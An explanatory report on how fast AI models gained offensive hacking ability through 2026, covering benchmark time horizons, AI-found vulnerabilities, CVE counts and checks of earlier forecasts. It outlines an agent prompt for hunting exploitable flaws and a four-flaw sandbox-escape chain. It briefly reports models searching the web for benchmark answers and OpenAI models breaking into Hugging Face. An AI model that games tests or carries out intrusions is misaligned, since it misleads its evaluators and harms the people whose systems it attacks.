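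Lyptus found that the best models of early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about three hours. Extrapolating Peters's trend gives about 18 minutes for February 2026. Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the tests. Peters, who was paying for the work personally, gave each model one attempt per task and at most 25 uses of its tools on the hacking puzzles. Peters also estimated most of the human times with an AI's help.

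The token budget for a run can matter as much as the model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that raising the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens lengthened the time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase equals ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus estimated, so a forecast of a model's horizon means little unless it specifies the token budget.

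### Did the doubling times hold?

In the spring of 2026, two new models exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI uses a stricter horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. From there, the horizon would reach eight hours in 23 months at the faster rate and 39 months at the slower one. About eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always completed five of the six.

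This comparison may exaggerate the surprise, since Sonnet 4.5 was not necessarily the best model of its time on these tasks. There were also only six long tasks, and AISI had timed people on them only a few times. But the faster trend did not depend on any single model, since the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time.

AISI had said that its curve was not a prediction, and it couldn't tell whether the two models' results were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. It could no longer use its test to find out, because the longest task took an expert only 12 hours. Without the token limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

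The best evidence on later models comes from AISI's practice networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. Mythos Preview solved one 32-step network in six of ten attempts and a second network in three of ten. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

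These results can't be converted into a doubling time, but they show no sign of a slowdown through December 2026. The horizon doubled within months rather than years, as the trends implied, but progress outpaced both of AISI's rates within months of their publication.

### Puzzles and real targets

Even if these scores are accurate, they may not measure hacking ability. Solutions to old contest puzzles are online, so models may have seen them in training. Peters cites research in which this raised scores on some benchmarks by up to 14 points, and Peters also caught models searching the web for the answers several times. A benchmark that every new model solves also can't be used to tell which model is better. AI World reports that by the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic no longer considered Cybench useful for tracking progress.

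Models have also found flaws that nobody planted, such as those in FreeBSD and Firefox. These finds are the best evidence of their ability, because no model could have memorized the answers. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* credits Opus 4.6 with over 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries that people had fuzzed for millions of CPU hours. It also reports that AISLE, which uses AI to search for flaws, found all 12 vulnerabilities that OpenSSL announced together in January 2026, some dating from 1998. Heelan's agents also wrote exploits for a new flaw in QuickJS.

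Unlike benchmark scores, the vulnerabilities that models discover in software people use come without a count of failed attempts. Benchmarks are therefore better for measuring how fast models improve, though the discoveries are better evidence that the ability carries over to such software.

Neither shows how well a model can attack a network while people are defending it. Zero Energy comes closer than a puzzle does, because it imitates the systems of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). But it is a simulation, and AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. The objection is therefore still reasonable for attacks on well-defended organisations, but after the discoveries of 2026 it no longer holds for finding flaws in widely used software.

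## Forecasts of who would gain, and the results so far, 2024 to 2026

Language models can find serious flaws in widely used software, but that doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. Between 2024 and 2026, the British government, a veteran security researcher and Anthropic made forecasts about this. Enough time has passed to check several of them.

### Britain's forecasts for 2025 and 2027

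The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024. It judged that AI would almost certainly make attacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years, mostly by improving methods that attackers already used, such as fraudulent emails. More advanced uses would need good data, expertise and money, and the NCSC thought them unlikely before 2025.

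In May 2025 the NCSC published a second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. Time to exploit had already fallen to days, and the NCSC thought AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It expected a divide between organisations that kept up with the new threats and a large number that did not. It judged that fully automated advanced attacks, with no skilled person involved, were unlikely before 2027.

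In British intelligence assessments, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95% and "unlikely" means 25% to 35%. The main forecast of 2024 is too vague to test, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been in 2024 and 2025 without AI. On public evidence, the NCSC was right that advanced uses would not come before 2025. The first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI came to light later. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks that discovering the exploit first may have prevented this.

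The 2025 forecast about speed looks right so far. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that VulnCheck found the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Faster attacks may not explain the whole drop, because when the number of new flaws grows quickly, the exploited ones will tend to be newer.

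The NCSC's forecast about fully automated attacks is harder to judge. It said advanced attacks of this kind were unlikely, meaning a 25% to 35% chance, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 may count as one. But the NCSC was describing hostile groups, and one such case doesn't make the forecast a bad one.

### "Find me zero days"

Thomas Ptacek, who had spent 15 years finding and exploiting flaws professionally, published the essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* in March 2026. He had talked to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who was finding serious flaws with a very short script. The script ran an agent once for every source file in a project, with a prompt saying that it was playing capture the flag and should look for an exploitable vulnerability, starting with that file. Changing the starting file kept the model from repeating the same search. The agent then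 checked each report in a second run. Ptacek put the success rate of the whole process at almost 100%.

Ptacek's main argument was about attention. Few people can write difficult exploits, and they have concentrated on browsers and phones because those pay best. Nearly everything else has been safer than its code deserved, as the EFF had noticed about thermostats in 2016. Once an agent can do the work for very little money, that protection disappears. From this he drew several forecasts:

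- Within a few months, agents would drastically change how people find flaws and write exploits. Much of the important research, perhaps most of it, would consist of asking an agent for zero-days.
- Agents would "soon" write full chains, meaning series of exploits that together get through every layer of a system's defenses.
- Attackers would aim at everything, including the routers, printers and databases of regional banks and hospitals. Repairing some of these takes a car journey and a person to push a button.
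- Open-source maintainers, who had complained of worthless AI-written reports, would get a steady supply of valid and serious ones.
- Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would have the same abilities nine months later.

None of the researchers he consulted disputed the forecast's general direction, but two doubted the details. One thought that layered defenses would keep exploitation difficult even after flaws became easy to find, and that people with good analysis tools would keep an advantage. The other pointed out that many exploit techniques have never appeared in writing, so models might not be able to learn them.

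### Anthropic's head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing about a week later, on 7 April. The company withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and gave it to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could secure important software before others had models as good. VulnCheck quotes Anthropic as saying it had already found "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities" and was reporting them to maintainers.

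In a report on the model published the same day, Carlini and colleagues said they expected language models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, but that attackers might gain at first if AI companies released such models carelessly. The plan therefore depended on how long the head start would last and how much defenders could fix in that time.

### More than 100,000 new flaws

Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* that VulnCheck had counted over 100,000 new CVEs for the year by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites a second count of 97,664 as of 14 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

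People who regularly forecast such totals did not predict this, even halfway through the year. At the start of 2026, FIRST, an international association of security teams, predicted more than 50,000 CVEs. It considered 70,000 to 100,000 possible, and its 90% range extended to almost 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). At mid-year, with six more months of data, it revised its forecast to about 66,000, as APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 67,000 by September, so the revised forecast was wrong within three months. The total has not yet exceeded the original 90% range, but at the pace of September to mid-November it would end the year near 120,000, slightly above that range.

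Part of the increase has causes other than AI. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that GitHub and VulnCheck had expanded their cataloguing and added old records, and that there is more software. In VulnCheck's judgment, researchers found most of the year's flaws with AI's help, but in its report on the first half of the year it could attribute only 1,061 flaws to AI. That number is surely too low, because CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting an entry.

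### A steady share of a doubled total

VulnCheck also found that attackers were still exploiting about 1.4% of the flaws, Loupia reports. This sounds reassuring, but a steady share of a doubled total is a doubled number:

1.4% of 48,150 = 674

1.4% of 97,664 = 1,367

If the share has held steady, defenders face about twice as many exploited flaws as a year earlier. Other counts show a smaller increase. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) reviewed CISA's list of flaws with evidence of exploitation. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own count in September, in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026).

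| Count | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CVEs | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November | 103% |
| Additions to CISA's list | 224 | 324 by 27 November | 45% |
| Exploited flaws Google tracked, per month | 10.6 | 17.6 (January to August) | 67% |

By CISA's and Google's counts, a smaller share of flaws was exploited, but the number of exploited flaws rose. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) puts the increase in Google's count at almost 100%, probably because it compares the same months of both years.

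The sources also disagree about the share. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports Google's figure of 0.23%, or one flaw in 431, which is a sixth of VulnCheck's. At the time of CyberScoop's report, VulnCheck's figure for 2025 was 1%, or 422 of more than 40,000 flaws. The organisations watch different systems and define exploitation differently, so each count is useful mainly for comparison with earlier counts made the same way.

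The more worrying result in Google's study is that exploited high-risk flaws increased much faster than exploited flaws overall. Google calls a flaw high-risk if an attacker could exploit it reliably, often on a wide scale, and do notable damage without having to overcome a major obstacle. Attackers exploited 28 such flaws in all of 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, about four times as many per month.

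Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to flaws that already had patches. They wrote that attackers might find it easier to have language models study patches, announcements and sample code than to look for new zero-days. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, quotes them as saying "It is possible", so they have not shown that this happened. Their averages support only part of the argument. Attackers used about seven more flaws a month than in 2025. Zero-days rose from eight a month to 11, which accounts for three of those seven. Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*, gives Google's earlier totals as 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. At 11 a month, attackers would have used 88 by the end of August 2026.

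A defender's discovery can help attackers, as Rescorla warned in 2004. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Within four days of the flaw's publication, one group of attackers was using it, and within a week five more were too. But this case does not seem typical. In VulnCheck's half-year report, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, roughly the same share as for all flaws.

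Half of the flaws Google identified as AI-found would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thinks this is largely because people point their agents at important systems. The difference does not show that models are naturally better at finding dangerous flaws.

### How Ptacek's forecasts turned out

Ptacek was right that the change would come within months. Dontje and Younan (2026), of Cisco's security research group Talos, report in *There's only so much code* that Microsoft averaged about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026, then published 975 in September and 1,415 in October. They attribute the increase across the industry mainly to models searching decades of old code. It is less clear whether most important research now consists of a simple request to an agent, because nobody has measured how researchers work.

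Talos also found that the models were discovering known types of flaw more efficiently but had not found a new type (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). This fits the view of Ptacek's colleague who expected agents to produce variations on documented methods, and it still leaves them many flaws to find.

The forecast about full chains came true almost at once. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had linked four vulnerabilities into an exploit that escaped both a browser's sandbox, which limits what a web page can do, and the operating system's sandbox. Layered defenses may still stop attackers with weaker models, but they are less of a barrier to agents than Ptacek's friend expected.

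There is less evidence about neglected devices. Many of the flaws published in 2026 were in products from a handful of suppliers, including Totolink, which makes cheap home routers, so researchers at least are now looking at such devices. The recorded attacks involve more familiar targets. Of the nearly 500 exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of the year, 163 were in systems for managing websites and 68 were in devices at the edge of company networks. But a small hospital may never learn that an intruder got in through its printer, so many such attacks could be happening without appearing in these lists. The forecast has no date and remains open.

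By Epoch AI's estimate, Ptacek's forecast about open models came true two months before its deadline. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October, implies that open models had reached the level that the best closed models had between mid-March and mid-April, about when he wrote.

If the same lag applies to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the estimate suggests that defenders had only about half a year before attackers could download a comparable model, in October or early November. The estimate is an average over tests, and open models may be further behind on the hardest exploits.

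### What 217 repairs out of 37,966 means

On 2 November, VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software, only 15 more than eight weeks earlier. That was 0.6% of the 37,966 total findings, and VulnCheck called it a "staggering failure".

The comparison is misleading, because maintainers had never heard of most of those findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the number reported but not fixed, which makes it possible to divide up the total:

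| Status on 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Not yet public | 30,617 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicates | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Other public findings | 177 |

Of the 5,083 findings that were fixed or waiting with maintainers, 4.3% were fixed, down from 8.8% in September. The share fell because Anthropic reported thousands more flaws in the weeks between, while the ledger listed hardly any new fixes.

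The ledger also undercounts repairs. Garrity (2026) pointed out in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the ledger showed 202 repairs in September, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches, so some repairs may be missing. Garrity, who writes VulnCheck's reviews, had separately traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by November. The ledger does not cover flaws that companies found in their own software with the same model.

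Anthropic attributes this to its human review of each finding, which it calls "the rate limiting step". The scanning service it launched in October skips that review and sends findings straight to maintainers who ask for them, which gives the maintainers more to check.

VulnCheck has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells data on vulnerabilities and exploits (Peterson, 2026, *Death By 20,000 PoCs*), and customers have more reason to buy such data if they believe raw totals are not very informative. Anthropic has the opposite interest, since large totals make its model look powerful. But the numbers in the dispute come mostly from Anthropic's ledger, so readers have more reason to be wary of VulnCheck's interpretation than of its arithmetic.

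Even the higher counts of repairs are modest. VulnCheck's 442 CVEs over seven months average 63 a month, while OSS-Fuzz helped to fix over 140 vulnerabilities a month between August 2023 and May 2025. The flaws Anthropic found may be more serious on average, but its models judged severity less reliably than the maintainers did. Of the flaws that both rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. If the maintainers' share applied to everything they had fixed or still had to assess, about 2,600 of the flaws would be serious. Anthropic's statement in April that it had found "thousands" is therefore plausible, but maintainers have confirmed far fewer.

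Maintainers' accounts support Ptacek's forecast that reports would flood in, but only partly support his forecast that they would be valid. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, received five findings from Mythos Preview in May. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. By October, curl was receiving so many reports, many from researchers with AI tools, that it changed its rules. Since 26 October, it has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where more people can help assess and fix them, and only the more serious ones in private. Cornelißen notes that more than 90% of reports in recent years were of low or medium severity.

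The flood of reports is also weakening the custom of giving software makers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Some researchers now publish immediately, arguing that if one AI found a flaw, any other could. That gives maintainers with a long queue even less time. By contrast, The Next Web reported that more than 150 of Anthropic's findings had passed the deadline in the company's own disclosure policy without an update.

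Large companies have coped much better. Microsoft published 1,415 advisories in October, more than it would have published in a year at its earlier rate. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributes the volume to language models. Attackers had already exploited only one of those flaws, and three of the 975 in September. Microsoft can search its own code, pay engineers to repair it and send the updates to its customers, while Anthropic has to persuade volunteers in hundreds of projects. The forecast that AI would help defenders find and repair flaws has already come true for companies like Microsoft.

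Customers still have to install the updates. In April 2026 the NCSC warned organisations to prepare for a wave of urgent updates, and this happened within months. In June, CISA responded to the growing number of flaws with new rules for US government agencies. Agencies must consider whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack and how much control it would give them. In the worst case, the agency has three days to install the fix and must check whether someone has already broken in. Rules like these help defenders spend their time well, but they allow many fixes to wait.

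### Attacks that nobody counts

In July VulnCheck concluded that AI was, for now, more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Its best evidence was that attackers began using only about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, presumably over the same months. This is good evidence against a sudden wave of fast attacks before July. Google's data, which run to the end of August, look worse, and neither study covers the months since open models caught up with the spring's models.

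The low rate of attacks on AI-found flaws is weaker evidence. By November attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, and VulnCheck took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But a defender found and reported these flaws, so attackers should have exploited very few of them if the repairs came in time. The list would also omit any flaws that attackers found with their own models and kept secret.

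It is rarely clear whether AI played a part, even in a known attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group has cautioned that its zero-day figures cover only the exploitation it tracks and may change as past incidents come to light. CISA's list counts flaws, not victims, so a flaw adds one entry whether attackers use it against ten companies or ten thousand. Public exploit code is no better a measure, because VulnCheck's researchers often find fake AI-written exploits for well-known flaws. The most common reason they reject a repository is that it contains no exploit code.

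Several forecasts about the next few years are too recent to judge. Dontje and Younan expect the number of new flaws to level off once models have worked through the old code and developers use them to check new code before release. They compare the present surge to the one in format string flaws, a type of mistake that researchers recognised in 2000. Discoveries of these flaws rose until 2005 and then declined. A Linux developer quoted by rgmoore (2026) in *Significant raise of reports* similarly hoped in March that people were clearing a long backlog. The comparison with format string flaws is encouraging but loose, because those were a single kind of mistake and models look for many kinds at once.

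Carlini and colleagues forecast that defenders will gain in the end, and Heelan forecast that computing budgets will matter more than hackers, but these forecasts have no dates either. Microsoft's monthly totals may give the earliest hint. If they fall well below October's 1,415 while Microsoft keeps searching as hard with newer models, its old code is probably running short of flaws that such models can find. If Google's count of exploited high-risk flaws keeps climbing at the same time, attackers are finding enough flaws elsewhere, or exploiting known ones before customers install the fixes.
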